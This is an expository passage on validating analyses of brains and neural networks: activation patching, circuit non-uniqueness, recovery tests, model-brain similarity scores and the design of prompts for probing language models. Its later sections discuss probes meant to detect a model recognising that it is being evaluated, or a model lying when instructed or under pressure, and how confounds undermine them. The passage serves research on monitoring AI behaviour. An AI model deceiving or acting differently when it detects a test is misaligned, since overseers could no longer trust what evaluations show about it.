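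Perturbations also test whether a model of one brain can predict what stimulation will do to another. García Alanis and colleagues call a model perturbationally valid if, after limited adaptation to a new person, it predicts the distribution of future activity from the current state and a controlled input. In the earlier examples of systems with two stable states, a model may reproduce passive activity around one state and miss the other state.

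The input gain b determines how much stimulation is needed to move the system from one state to the other. If the rest of the dynamics are −x³ + x and there is little noise, a lasting input u removes the lower stable state when bu exceeds 0.385. An input of 0.5 does this if b = 1 but not if b = 0.5.

García Alanis and colleagues trained networks on 60 simulated systems and adapted them to 20 new ones by changing only three numbers for each. Training on driven systems helped most when the researchers had only two to five measurements of a new system. With more measurements, a simple model with the correct equation did about as well without earlier training. The simulation had no hidden variables, and the researchers tested only one input strength just outside the training range. The results therefore support adding perturbations to the data, but don't show that such models would work for patients.

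### Activation patching

Artificial networks permit perturbations that no brain experiment can match, because a researcher can set any activation to any value. In activation patching, the value comes from another run of the same network:

1. Run the network on a clean input, such as "The capital of France is", and store its activations.
2. Run it on a corrupted input that leads to a different answer.
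3. Repeat the corrupted run, but replace one activation with the stored value.
4. Measure how far the output returns towards that of the clean run.

If patching an activation restores the answer "Paris", that activation carries something the answer depends on in this comparison. But the result depends on how the researcher corrupted the input. Suppose the network's score for "Paris" is s × k, where s is 1 if the country is France and k is 1 if the question is about a capital. The table shows the percentage of the score that each patch restores.

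| Corrupted input | Patching s | Patching k |
|---|---|---|
| Another country, same question | 100 | 0 |
| Same country, another question | 0 | 100 |
| Another country and another question | 0 | 0 |

Both units are necessary in every row, but at most one appears to matter. A later section discusses how to choose prompts for such comparisons.

Hu and colleagues cite evidence that the results also vary with the measure of success. Suppose the log odds of the correct answer are 6 in the clean run, −6 in the corrupted run and −3 after patching. The patch reverses 25 percent of the drop in log odds, but it raises the probability only from 0.002 to 0.047, which is less than 5 percent of the drop in probability. A researcher who looks only at probabilities might discard a component that contributes a quarter of the effect.

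Redundancy can also make the result of patching depend on its direction. Suppose the output is the larger of two activations, and both are 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted one. Patching either clean activation into the corrupted run restores the output completely. Patching either corrupted activation into the clean run changes nothing, because the other activation is still 1. Large networks behave somewhat like this. When researchers remove an attention head, a component that moves information between words, later components can partly compensate, and the extent of this self-repair varies between inputs. Testing components in both directions and in pairs makes such redundancy easier to find.

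### Several explanations that pass the same tests

In the redundant network, a circuit containing only the first unit reproduces the output, and so does one containing only the second. A researcher who stops after finding one would not know about the other. Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, examined this problem in networks small enough that they could list every candidate explanation. They found that several circuits could reproduce a network's behaviour, that one circuit could have several interpretations, and that several algorithms could match the same network's internal states.

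The last result is the most surprising, because matching an algorithm to internal states seems like a strong test. The researcher chooses a map that translates activations into the algorithm's variables, replaces one variable's value with its value from another run, translates the result back into activations and lets the network continue. The algorithm passes if it always predicts the network's resulting output.

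A network that reports whether an odd number of three bits (a, b and c) are 1 shows how two algorithms can both pass. Algorithm 1 first checks whether a and b differ, then combines the result with c. Algorithm 2 first checks whether b and c differ, then combines the result with a. Suppose a layer of the network stores just a, b and c.

To test algorithm 1, the researcher translates the layer into three quantities, which are b, c, and whether a and b differ. Changing the third while keeping b and c fixed is the same as flipping a, so the network's answer flips, as algorithm 1 predicts. To test algorithm 2, the researcher uses a, b, and whether b and c differ. Changing the third is now the same as flipping c, and the answer flips again. Both algorithms pass for all inputs, although the network might use neither and count the 1s instead.

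In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved more generally that, under assumptions they consider reasonable, an arbitrarily complex map can match any network to any algorithm. They also found maps that perfectly matched randomly initialized language models to an algorithm for a task those models could not perform. In such cases, the map performs the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

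One reply is to allow only certain maps, usually linear ones. This excludes both maps in the three-bit example, because whether two bits differ is not a linear function of the bits. But the conclusion then depends on assuming that the network represents its variables linearly, much as the conclusion about whether a brain multiplies or adds depended on assuming a linear encoding. Testing on new inputs exposes maps that only fit the examples used to train them, but it cannot exclude either map in the three-bit example, because both work for every input.

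A researcher can also test more than one layer. If the network follows algorithm 1, a later layer may keep c and whether a and b differ, but not a and b separately. No map can then recover whether b and c differ, so algorithm 2 fails at that layer. If the network discards nothing until its final step, this test will not separate the algorithms, but the researcher can still examine the weights to see which quantities the network combines first.

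Some researchers reply that an explanation does not have to be unique if it predicts the network's behaviour and lets people change it. That is reasonable when the tests cover the planned use. But a researcher who wants to remove a behaviour from the redundant network needs to know about both circuits, because disabling one would leave the behaviour intact. Hu and colleagues suggest looking for a description that stays the same across conditions, and cite studies in which the algorithm remained fairly consistent during training and across model sizes while the components implementing it changed. The researcher can then claim to have identified the algorithm without claiming that only one set of components implements it.

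## Testing the analysis on systems whose computation is known

A well-designed experiment can still give the wrong answer if the analysis cannot identify the correct computation. Researchers can check for this by running the analysis on a system whose computation they already know, such as a simulation, an artificial network or a computer chip.

### A recovery test for two kinds of division

For a set of rival models, a recovery test has three steps:

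1. Simulate many experiments from each rival, using the planned stimuli, the planned number of trials and the noise level measured in a pilot recording.
2. Fit every rival to every simulated experiment, exactly as you would with real data.
3. Count how often each rival wins, separately for each true model.

The counts form a table called a confusion matrix, with one row for each true model and one column for each winning model. If some models are more flexible than others, the winner should be the one that best predicts new simulated trials, because a flexible model can fit the noise in the trials it was fitted to.

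Pooled division and self-saturation both predict a response of 0.5 to a grating at contrast 0.2 without a mask, so the analysis can do no better than chance at choosing between them, however many trials there are. With the mask from the earlier example, pooled division predicts 0.17 and self-saturation 0.5. The analysis picks the model whose prediction is nearer the average response, so it makes an error when noise pushes that average past the midpoint, which is 0.167 from each prediction. If trial noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, this distance is 1.67 standard deviations on a single trial, and the error rate is about 5 percent. Averaging four trials halves the noise and reduces the error rate to 0.04 percent.

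These figures apply when the experimenter knows that σ² is 0.04. If the experimenter has to fit σ², a masked response of 0.17 no longer rules out self-saturation, because self-saturation with σ² = 0.2 gives the same response. The experimenter then needs readings with and without the mask. The table gives approximate error rates for both cases.

| Readings | σ² | Errors if pooled division is true | Errors if self-saturation is true |
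|---|---|---|---|
| No mask, any number of trials | Known or fitted | 50% | 50% |
| One with the mask | Known | 5% | 5% |
| Four with the mask | Known | 0.04% | 0.04% |
| One with and one without | Fitted | 11% | 4% |
| Four with and four without | Fitted | 0.6% | 0.02% |

Fitting σ² makes the errors unequal. Self-saturation can partly match pooled division by predicting 0.33 for both readings, but no value of σ² brings pooled division that close to two readings of 0.5. An average error rate would not show this difference.

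The results also depend on the noise estimate. If the true standard deviation were 0.3, a single masked trial with σ² known would give the wrong answer 29 percent of the time. *Scalable Simulation-Based Model Inference with Test-Time Complexity Control* (2026) likewise reports that models are easier to identify at lower noise levels. The test is therefore worth repeating at several plausible noise levels.

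A confusion matrix covers only systems on the list of rival models. In the earlier example, a mask that subtracts from a self-saturating neuron's drive also lowered the response to 0.17, so the analysis would nearly always classify such a neuron as pooled division. Adding a few systems of this kind to the simulations shows how often the analysis selects a model with high confidence when none of the rivals is right.

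### Known networks in place of the brain

Neuroscientists often rank deep neural networks by how well they predict recordings from the visual system. In *System Identification of Neural Systems*, Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023) tested whether such rankings can identify the right network. They had found that very different networks received almost the same scores, with a standard deviation below 0.03 in three of the four areas of macaque visual cortex they examined. Either the networks were equally good models of those areas or the method could not tell them apart.

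The study replaced the brain with a network whose computation was known. It used six architectures. Three were convolutional networks, which apply the same local filters across an image (AlexNet, VGG11 and ResNet18). The others were a recurrent network (CORnet-S), a transformer (ViT-B/32) and MLP-Mixer. Each network served in turn as the target, and all six were compared on how well they explained its activations. The correct candidate had the same architecture and training data as the target but a different random starting point, except for MLP-Mixer, where the two were identical. The activations contained no noise.

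From each target layer, Han and colleagues sampled 3,000 units. This was generous, because they estimated that coverage comparable to brain recordings would be between 1 and 200 units per layer. They compared two scores:

- **Linear regression** predicts each target unit from a weighted sum of the candidate's units. The score is the median correlation between predicted and actual activations on images left out of the fit.
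- **Centered kernel alignment (CKA)** compares how similarly the two networks relate the images to one another, without matching individual units.

The formula for CKA is

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

X and Y are the activations of the candidate and the target, with one row per image and one column per unit. Each unit's average has been subtracted. The bars stand for the square root of the sum of the squared entries. CKA is 1 if the similarities between images are the same in both networks, apart from their overall scale.

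Regression picked the correct architecture for most target layers but a wrong one for several layers of VGG11, ResNet18 and CORnet-S. In one case, the recurrent CORnet-S scored higher than the correct candidate for ResNet18, which has no recurrent connections. A researcher who did not know the target would have wrongly inferred recurrence. In other layers, the correct candidate scored highest, but not by a statistically significant margin.

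The correct candidate always scored highest on CKA, although some others came close. When Han and colleagues used all the target's units instead of 3,000, its score was clearly the highest. *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (2025) helps explain why. It shows that CKA falls as fewer neurons are sampled and can be completely misleading when the sample is small. *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025) derives a correction for recordings that include only a sample of both the neurons and the stimuli.

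### The identifiability index and the choice of images

To compare sets of images, Han and colleagues defined an identifiability index:

index = (score of the correct candidate − average score of the others) / (their sum)

If the correct candidate scores 0.8 and the others average 0.6, the index is 0.2/1.4, or about 0.14. An index of zero means that the correct candidate scores the same as the average wrong one.

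The index can be positive even when the analysis picks the wrong candidate. Suppose the correct candidate scores 0.80, one wrong candidate scores 0.82 and the other four score 0.50. The wrong candidates average 0.56, so the index is 0.17, higher than in the first example, even though a wrong candidate has the highest score. A researcher should therefore also report which wrong candidates were mistaken for the correct one.

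The index was higher for photographs and for images of synthetic objects than for images of texture and noise, and it rose with the depth of the target layer. Texture and noise did worse even in early layers, which correspond to the brain areas that researchers often study with such images. Photographs from the web worked as well as those from the networks' training set, and often better. Han and colleagues concluded that natural image statistics may be enough for identification.

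But the sets also differed in size. There were 135 images of texture and noise, compared with 3,200 synthetic objects and 3,000 photographs from each source. Han and colleagues describe no control for this, such as repeating the analysis with 135 photographs.

The difference in set size could greatly affect CKA. If two networks have 3,000 units each and their activations are independent Gaussian noise, their CKA for n images is about 3,000/(3,000 + n). This is 0.96 for 135 images and 0.50 for 3,000, although the networks have nothing in common. Correlations between real units make this bias smaller, but any that remains raises every candidate's score and so lowers the index. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) shows that the uncorrected score can make even random data look aligned with a network. The small set also hurts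 regression, which had about 108 texture images to learn from in each fit, compared with 2,400 photographs. Natural images may have a real advantage, but this comparison cannot show how much of it comes from their content.

### Recognizing a type of architecture

Nobody expects a candidate to match the brain in every detail, so recognizing a general type of computation is a more realistic task. Han and colleagues tested whether the scores could distinguish convolution from attention, which transformers use to combine information from different parts of an image. They compared 12 convolutional networks and 14 transformers with three targets that were not among the candidates.

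The two types' scores overlapped in almost all layers. With CKA, the types did not differ significantly in one layer of VGG13 and seven layers of ResNet34, both convolutional networks, or in seven layers of a transformer. With regression, they did not differ significantly in three, six and one layers of these networks, respectively. A researcher who tested only one network of each type could easily have reached the wrong conclusion.

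Han and colleagues' optimistic reading of their results is that both scores identify architectures reasonably well under ideal conditions and do better in deeper layers. Their pessimistic reading is that success varies with the target and the images, and that even a difference as basic as whether a network uses convolution or attention has little effect on the scores. They also found that AlexNet predicted the brain about as well as it predicted another AlexNet. If a network with the brain's architecture would score no higher than this, searching for higher scores cannot find that architecture. They suggest designing stimuli for particular architectural questions. For example, testing whether distant parts of an image interact could distinguish a network with dense connections from one with only local connections.

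### Adding noise

The optimistic reading depends partly on the absence of noise. In *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, Avitan and Golan (2025) ran a recovery test with realistic noise, using human judgements instead of brain recordings. In the original experiment, people saw three photographs and chose the odd one out. Avitan and Golan fitted 20 vision networks to about 4.5 million of these choices, allowing each network a linear transformation of its activations. They then simulated choices from each fitted network, with enough randomness to match the variability of real people's choices, and fitted all 20 networks from scratch to the simulated choices.

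The network that had generated the data won less than 20 percent of the time with a few thousand simulated choices, less than half the time with 100,000, and less than 80 percent of the time with 4.2 million. The errors were systematic, with one network often winning on data that others had generated. Giving every network the same number of adjustable weights did not help.

The linear transformation contributed to the problem because it made the networks more alike, although it also made them better at predicting people's choices. Networks that it changed a lot were especially likely to be outperformed by another network on data they had generated. A more restricted transformation, or none, made the true network easier to recover but made predictions of real people's choices less accurate. Avitan and Golan caution that the trade-off may be milder or more severe for neural recordings, and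 that a real brain will not be among the candidates.

### Mappings that work between animals

Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2025), in *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms*, dispute that such a trade-off is inevitable. They propose finding the strictest kind of mapping that predicts one animal's activity from another's without losing accuracy, then using that kind of mapping to compare model and brain.

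They first looked for this mapping in a population of artificial networks that differed only in their random starting points and the order of their training data. Linear regression from one network to another was only moderately accurate in the middle layers. The nonlinear function at the output of each unit caused most of the error, because activations before that function were nearly linearly related. A mapping that undid the function, applied a linear transformation and then reapplied the function predicted the other network more accurately than regression and separated different layers better. Matching units one to one was too strict to align even the same layer in two networks, while a flexible seven-layer network made different layers look too similar.

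An approximate version of the mapping was also the most accurate in recordings from 31 mice. In human brain scans, which may be too coarse to reveal the nonlinearity, ordinary regression did best.

Thobani and colleagues also recommend predicting in both directions, the brain from the model and the model from the brain. Suppose a brain area represents only an object's size, model A also represents only size, and model B represents size and colour. Both models can predict the brain perfectly, because regression can ignore colour. But if size and colour vary independently, the brain can predict everything in model A and only the size in model B. In human data, predicting the models from the brain distinguished several models that the usual direction could not. However, the brain could also fail to predict a feature because the neurons that represent it weren't recorded, a problem Thobani and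 colleagues plan to study.

These results show that accuracy and the ability to separate responses can improve together. Thobani and colleagues mainly measured how well the new mapping separated layers and brain areas, so we can't conclude that it would have recovered the right network in Avitan and Golan's test. Evidence about stricter measures is mixed. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) found that linear prediction separated models and cortical regions less reliably than measures that preserve the tuning of individual units or the distances between activity patterns.

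Comparing brains with one another can also show when a dataset is no longer useful for choosing between models. Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, propose that a model should be as similar to a brain as one brain is to another. On a standard set of recordings from the macaque's inferior temporal cortex, a high-level visual area, models already reach about 90 percent of that level. Han and colleagues used the images from this dataset, which show synthetic objects, in their main test. Ranking more models on these recordings is unlikely to reveal which one is right, so researchers need new stimuli.

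### The microprocessor

All these tests use an analysis to choose from a list of candidates. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) instead asked what standard methods would reveal to someone without such a list. They simulated the MOS 6502, a processor found in early home computers and game consoles, as it started three video games. They could record all 3,510 of its transistors without noise and knew every connection.

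Many of the results resembled published findings about brains:

- **Lesions.** Jonas and Kording disabled each transistor in turn. In 1,560 cases none of the games would start, and in 186 cases exactly one would not. It would be easy to call one of the 186 a "Donkey Kong transistor", but these transistors perform simple operations, such as parts of an addition, that have nothing to do with a particular game.
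- **Tuning curves.** Some transistors' activity depended strongly on the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, although none of the examples that Jonas and Kording examined was directly involved in setting it.
- **Connections.** A method that infers influence from whether one region's past activity helps to predict another's found some real pathways. It also missed the accumulator's influence on the registers, two of the processor's stores for data, in one game.
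- **Population patterns.** A method that summarizes all the activity with six patterns found some that closely followed the processor's clock and the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory.

The last result is correct, but it does not explain how the processor executes an instruction. Jonas and Kording concluded that the methods found structure in the data without revealing how the processor works, and that more data would not have solved the problem.

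One objection is that a processor is a poor stand-in for a brain, because engineers designed it, its transistors are all of one type, and each has far fewer inputs than a neuron. Jonas and Kording agree that generalizing calls for caution, but they reply that most of these differences should make the processor easier to understand. Their reply is good for lesions and for inferring connections, since the problems they found there also arise in brains. It is weaker for tuning curves, because interpreting one requires assuming that a unit does much the same job throughout the experiment. That assumption is more plausible for a neuron in V1 than for a transistor that every part of a program uses.

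The choice of inputs also limits what the study shows. Starting a game involves many operations at once, and Jonas and Kording did not control which instruction the processor was executing. They point out that lesions would have been more informative if the processor had repeated one mathematical operation, and that knowing about adders would have let them search for one. The study is therefore strong evidence against exploring a complex system with uncontrolled inputs and no specific hypotheses, but weaker evidence against experiments that use stimuli chosen to distinguish between stated hypotheses.

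The simulated zebrafish from earlier sections is a closer stand-in for a brain, and *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* used it to test a search that writes and improves its own models. The fish saw four patterns of visual motion, but the search had data from only three. Its best unconstrained model predicted new data from those three far better than standard forecasting methods, but its accuracy fell sharply on the fourth. When given a diagram of which connections exist, the search found a model that did much better on the fourth pattern and whose errors in estimating the influences between neurons were more than 30 times smaller. Testing a model on an unfamiliar type of stimulus can therefore show that its mechanism is wrong, even for a real brain, where the true connections are unknown. The simulation had only 36 recorded units and no missing neurons, so the same search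 may do worse with real recordings.

### Networks built to run a known algorithm

Researchers who study language models can test their methods on a network whose computation they chose in advance. *Tracr* (2023) introduced a compiler that turns a short, readable program into the weights of a transformer. For example, a program might compute, at each position in a text, the fraction of letters so far that are x. In the compiled network, one component could mark every x with a 1 and every other letter with a 0, and an attention head could average the marks. A method for finding circuits should identify these two components and the connection between them. According to *Tracr*, other researchers have successfully used compiled networks to evaluate an automatic circuit-finding method.

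A method's score has to count the components it wrongly includes as well as those it correctly finds, because a method that always reported the whole network would find every component of the true circuit. In a network with eight attention heads, three of them in the circuit, such a method would find all three but wrongly include five. Compiled networks can be too small to test for this error, since they usually have only one or two heads and may have none outside the circuit.

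*InterpBench* (2024) provides 85 networks that have known circuits and are more realistic than compiled ones. It starts from compiled programs but trains new networks to follow them. These networks have up to four heads so that some can lie outside the circuit. The training repeatedly swaps an activation between two runs and adjusts the network until the output changes as it would in the program. It also trains the components outside the circuit to have no effect on the output.

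The collection includes another network, with 24 attention heads, trained to implement a simplified version of a circuit proposed for the language model GPT-2. The circuit completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the name "Mary". A method that finds the circuit in this small network can detect circuits of that kind. Finding it there does not confirm that GPT-2 uses the proposed circuit, because training built the circuit into the small network.

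*A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) warns that features and algorithms identified in compiled networks may not generalize to ordinary trained models. A compiled network contains one deliberate solution, while a trained model can have the redundancy and self-repair described earlier. A method designed to find a single circuit could therefore succeed every time on compiled networks and still miss half the mechanism in a trained model.

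Failure on these tests is more informative than success, because a method that cannot find a short program in a small network, with every activation available and no noise, is unlikely to find a more complicated one in a large model. The exception is a method that relies on something the small network lacks, such as many similar components.

These tests would be more demanding if they included two more kinds of network. Networks with two redundant circuits would show whether the method finds both. Networks that do not contain the algorithm, including randomly initialized ones, would show how often the method falsely detects it. Without this second kind, a method that allows the arbitrarily complex maps described in the previous section would get a perfect score, even though such maps can match an algorithm to a random network.

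## Designing the prompts for a probing experiment on a language model

Researchers can record every unit in a language model without measurement noise, which they cannot do in a brain. The same prompt produces the same activations every time, apart from tiny rounding differences, so repeating it adds nothing. Choosing inputs, however, is harder than in vision experiments. An experimenter can set the contrast and orientation of a grating separately, but two prompts that differ in one property usually also differ in topic, length, format and wording.

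Researchers typically collect prompts with and without some property and train a probe to tell them apart from the model's activations. Most probes read the residual stream, which *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes as the model's central channel. It holds a list of numbers for each token (a word or part of a word), and every layer adds its output to those numbers. The simplest probe uses the difference between the two groups' average activations as its direction. Logistic regression, also common, fits the weights that best predict which prompts have the property.

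### Defining the property and listing what varies with it

The researcher should first define the property precisely enough that two people would give each prompt the same label. "The model is being evaluated" might mean that the prompt comes from a standard test, that it includes an announcement of a test, or that somebody is watching. A prompt can have any one of these properties without the others.

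The next step is to list everything that might vary with the property, such as topic, length, language, tone, format, the source of the text and the system prompt (the instructions before the user's message). A classifier that uses only word counts can reveal some of these confounds. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, ran this check on 400 prompts that several studies have used to measure whether models can tell a test from ordinary use. The classifier reached an AUC of 0.993. (The AUC is the probability that a random test prompt scores higher than a random ordinary-use prompt, so 0.5 is chance.) Words such as "choice" indicated a test, and words such as "write" and "message" indicated ordinary use. Any probe direction that responds to multiple-choice format would therefore do well on these prompts.

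The researcher can then deal with each factor on the list in one of three ways. Holding it constant is simple, but limits the conclusion to that one value. Matching gives both groups of prompts the same distribution of the factor, such as the same distribution of lengths. Crossing includes every combination of the property and the factor equally often, which also shows whether the two interact.

### How a format can dominate a probe

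Suppose the property shifts the activations by 1 in one direction, and a multiple-choice format shifts them by 3 in a direction at right angles to it. If half of all prompts have the property, half have the format, and the correlation between the two is ρ, the difference between the group averages is

(1, 3ρ)

A correlation of 0.2 means 60 percent of the prompts with the property have the format, compared with 40 percent of those without it. The table's last two columns show how much each factor changes a prompt's score when the probe uses this difference as its direction.

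| Correlation | Probe direction | Cosine with the property direction | Effect of the property | Effect of the format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 3) | 0.32 | 1 | 9 |
| 0.2 | (1, 0.6) | 0.86 | 1 | 1.8 |
| 0 | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Even with a cosine of 0.86, the format affects the score almost twice as much as the property does. The property has the larger effect only if the correlation is below 1/9, or about 0.11.

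Some fitted classifiers can correct for a partial correlation. Linear discriminant analysis does so by giving less weight to directions that vary a lot within each group. If the correlation is 0.2 and the noise in each direction has a standard deviation of 0.5, the direction it finds has a cosine above 0.99 with the property direction. But if the property and the format always coincide, the format does not vary within either group, so the method cannot correct for it and also gives (1, 3).

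Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, tested a real case of this confound in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model. Earlier studies had trained probes to distinguish benchmark questions from ordinary user requests and taken their success as a sign that models recognize evaluations. Devbunova crossed the purpose of the prompt with its format, using four sets:

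- structured evaluation prompts from three standard benchmarks
- free-form user requests from ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations
- the same kind of user requests, which another language model had rewritten as benchmark questions
- free-form evaluation prompts, for which Devbunova used the opening lines of dialogues in a benchmark called MuTual

The table gives the percentage of each set that the probe classified as evaluation.

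| Training prompts | Structured evaluation | Free-form evaluation | Free-form requests | Structured requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose and format coincide | 98.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 94.5 |
| Purpose and format crossed | 98.5 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 7.2 |

The first row gives the prediction from the two-direction example. With the direction (1, 3), a prompt with only the format scores 9 and a prompt with only the property scores 1. The midpoint between the training groups is 5, so the probe misclassifies both prompts.

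Devbunova also ruled out length and tone as explanations. The benchmark prompts had a median length of 248 characters and the user requests 113, so Devbunova selected requests with matching lengths for the confounded training set. When Devbunova rewrote requests in an academic tone but kept their format, the probe classified almost none of them as evaluation. Some of the rewritten questions accidentally contained answers, which partly hid the effect. Before Devbunova removed these answers, the confounded probe classified only 55 to 70 percent of the multiple-choice rewrites as evaluation.

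The second row is harder to interpret because crossing the format removed the format confound but left the source as a possible one. All the requests came from ShareGPT, all the evaluation prompts came from four other collections, and the test prompts came from the same collections as the training prompts. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) describes the result as the recovery of a genuine signal about context, but a probe that recognized the typical topics of ShareGPT could do just as well. The opening line of a dialogue need not contain any sign of a test, so the score of 100 percent suggests that the probe recognized the collection.

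### The wording of the instruction

Using the same text in both conditions removes the confound with source. The researcher then adds an instruction that introduces the property and changes nothing else. But the researcher can word this instruction in many ways, and the wording can matter more than anything else in the experiment.

Natarajan, Jain and colleagues studied deception probes in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (February 2026). They gave Gemma 2 9B each factual statement as its own response, once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to be deceptive. They trained the probe to tell which instruction preceded the statement. They left out the last five tokens of each statement so that the probe could not succeed by detecting whether the statement was true.

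Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes with different combinations of four choices and tested them on other examples of deception. In Gemma, the pair of system prompts, one honest and one deceptive, explained 70.6 percent of the variance in AUC. The layer explained 2.7 percent, the set of facts 2.5 percent and the choice of tokens 0.6 percent. In the larger Llama 3.3 70B, the system prompts explained 71.0 percent and the layer 5.8 percent. These shares depend on how widely each choice varied, and they compared only three layers of Gemma, so the result does not show that the layer seldom matters.

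The probe trained with the standard instruction pair had an AUC of 0.984 on a test in which the model lied because the prompt told it to. When the model lied under pressure, for example while playing a company's spokesperson, the AUC was 0.374. A value below 0.5 means the probe usually rated honest answers as more deceptive than dishonest ones. An instruction pair about lying under pressure raised the AUC to 0.697, but the researchers chose this pair after seeing every pair's results on the same data. In a fairer test, they wrote new examples of 16 types of deception. The probe designed for each type ranked among the top three on that type in 8 of the 16 cases.

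Natarajan and colleagues conclude that the probes detect an intention to deceive, because changing the instructions mattered far more than changing the facts. But the statement is identical in both conditions, so the same result would occur if the probes detected something else the instructions change, such as a shift into role-play. The standard probe also flagged many harmless pieces of fiction.

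Noël's August 2026 study shows that prompt wording can even reverse a conclusion. Two earlier studies had reached conflicting conclusions about whether larger models show more or less evaluation awareness. Noël wrote six instructions that announce an evaluation and six that describe ordinary use, combined them into 36 pairs, and added the same task text to each. For every pair, the probe direction was the difference between the average activations. A model's score was the largest absolute difference between the AUC and 0.5 across layers.

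Across four Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, the correlation between this score and the logarithm of model size ranged from −0.99 to +0.94. It was positive for 21 of the pairs and negative for 15, and both published results lay within the range. When Noël contrasted one evaluation instruction with an instruction about an agent partway through a job, the score rose from 0.170 in the smallest model to 0.217 in the largest. When Noël contrasted the same evaluation instruction with a private everyday chat, the score fell from 0.242 to 0.188.

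Correlations across four models can easily be noise, so Noël calculated the slopes separately on two halves of the test prompts. The slopes from the two halves correlated at 0.87, after a correction for the smaller number of prompts in each, so the trend with model size is mostly a stable effect of the instruction pair.

The directions themselves also differed. Two directions from the same pair of instructions but different tasks had a cosine of 0.9995, while directions from different pairs averaged 0.37. About 27 percent of the variance in the directions was common to all pairs, 40 percent was specific to the evaluation instruction and 32 percent to the ordinary one. If the specific parts are unrelated to one another, the direction from a single pair has a cosine of √0.27 = 0.52 with the common direction. Averaging all 36 directions reduces each specific part to a sixth, so the cosine rises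 to

√(0.27 / (0.27 + 0.40/6 + 0.32/6)) = 0.83

Some of the disagreement may come from differences in meaning as well as wording, because Noël's evaluation instructions described different situations, such as a monitored trial and a leaderboard. A researcher interested in only one of these situations should vary the wording but keep the situation the same.

### How many instructions an experiment needs

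Adding test prompts does not make up for using a single instruction pair. Suppose a researcher wants to rank models, using k instruction pairs and n sets of test prompts. The reliability of the ranking is

V / (V + P/k + I/n + R/(k n))

V is the variance of the true differences between models. P measures how much those differences change from one instruction pair to another, I measures how much they change from one set of test prompts to another, and R is the remaining variance. With one instruction pair and one set of test prompts, Noël estimated a reliability of 0.018. An unlimited number of test prompts would raise it only to 0.021, because P/k stays the same, while an unlimited number of instruction pairs would raise it to 0.54. Similarly, recording more neurons could not reduce the noise they shared, as discussed in an earlier section.

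Noël recommends about nine instruction pairs for a reliability of 0.8, if models really differ as much as the published scores suggest. With the smaller differences that Noël measured in the Qwen2.5 models, no number of pairs would be enough. These estimates come from only four models. A single pair was unreliable in all three model families tested, but its reliability ranged from 0.012 to 0.263, so the number of pairs needed will vary.

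### Prompts varied on purpose

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, had more success by varying the likely confounds from the start. They wanted to detect conversations that could lead to significant harm. When they had GPT-4o generate prompts directly, the prompts relied too much on a few revealing words. They therefore asked it to write pairs of situations first, one high-stakes and one low-stakes, and then to write a message for each, making the two messages as similar as possible.

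The messages were in English, French, German or Hindi, ranged from about 20 to 200 words, and used four tones and several styles. The researchers trained probes on one variation, such as messages in one language, and tested them on the others. None of these factors had a significant effect on accuracy. On six outside datasets, including medical conversations and social media posts, a probe on Llama 3.3 70B had an average AUC of 0.916.

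Some confounds remained. A classifier that used only word counts reached 88.9 percent accuracy on the training data, and the word "emergency" made the probe flag a harmless question about leaving through an emergency exit. But a classifier using word statistics did far worse than the probe on the outside datasets, so the probe was not relying on word statistics alone. GPT-4o labelled both the training and the test data, so the probe may have learned to detect what GPT-4o labels as high stakes, although people who checked some of the labels mostly agreed with them.

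These results are compatible with Noël's, because very different directions can classify the same prompts accurately. Suppose two groups of prompts differ by 6 standard deviations along the property direction, and two probe directions each have a cosine of 0.61 with that direction but nothing else in common. Their cosine with each other is 0.61², or 0.37. Each probe direction still separates the groups by 3.7 standard deviations, so a threshold halfway between the groups misclassifies about 3 percent of prompts. Either direction therefore works as a detector, but the two are not interchangeable for a researcher who wants to interpret the direction or compare its scores between models.

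### Choosing the token and the layer

In most language models, a token's activations depend only on the text up to that point, so a probe has to read a token that comes after the relevant information. The last token is a common choice, but McKenzie and colleagues found that it consistently worked badly for detecting high-stakes conversations. Probes that combined activations from all the tokens did better, probably because the stakes often depend on the whole conversation.

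The best token position to probe can also vary between datasets. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, trained probes to detect malicious prompts and compared the last token of the user's message with the final token before the model's reply. On HarmBench, accuracy was 43 percent with the first position and 65 percent with the second. On llmail, it was 71 percent with the first and 29 percent with the second. A researcher who picks the better position separately for each test set will overestimate how well the probe works on new prompts. McKenzie and colleagues avoided this problem when choosing a layer by using cross-validation on the training data.

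Averaging activations over all tokens is a problem when one group of prompts contains an extra instruction, because the average then includes the instruction's own words. Noël checked for this by using only the last token, and the directions from different instruction pairs disagreed about as much as they had with averaging, with a cosine of 0.35.

Smaller details also affect the results. Noël tried 12 ways of processing the activations that all fit the same published description but differed in choices such as which layers to include and whether to shorten long prompts. These choices explained 27.5 percent of the variance in the scores, more than any other factor. At one point, encoding line breaks differently changed the sign of a main result. Reports of probing experiments should therefore include these details and the exact text of the prompts.

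### Holding out whole kinds of prompt

Testing a probe on randomly chosen prompts from the training datasets does not reveal a confound shared by those datasets. Fomin collected 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets. Six contained only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones, so identifying a prompt's dataset was often enough to label it correctly. A separate classifier identified the dataset with 96.6 percent accuracy.

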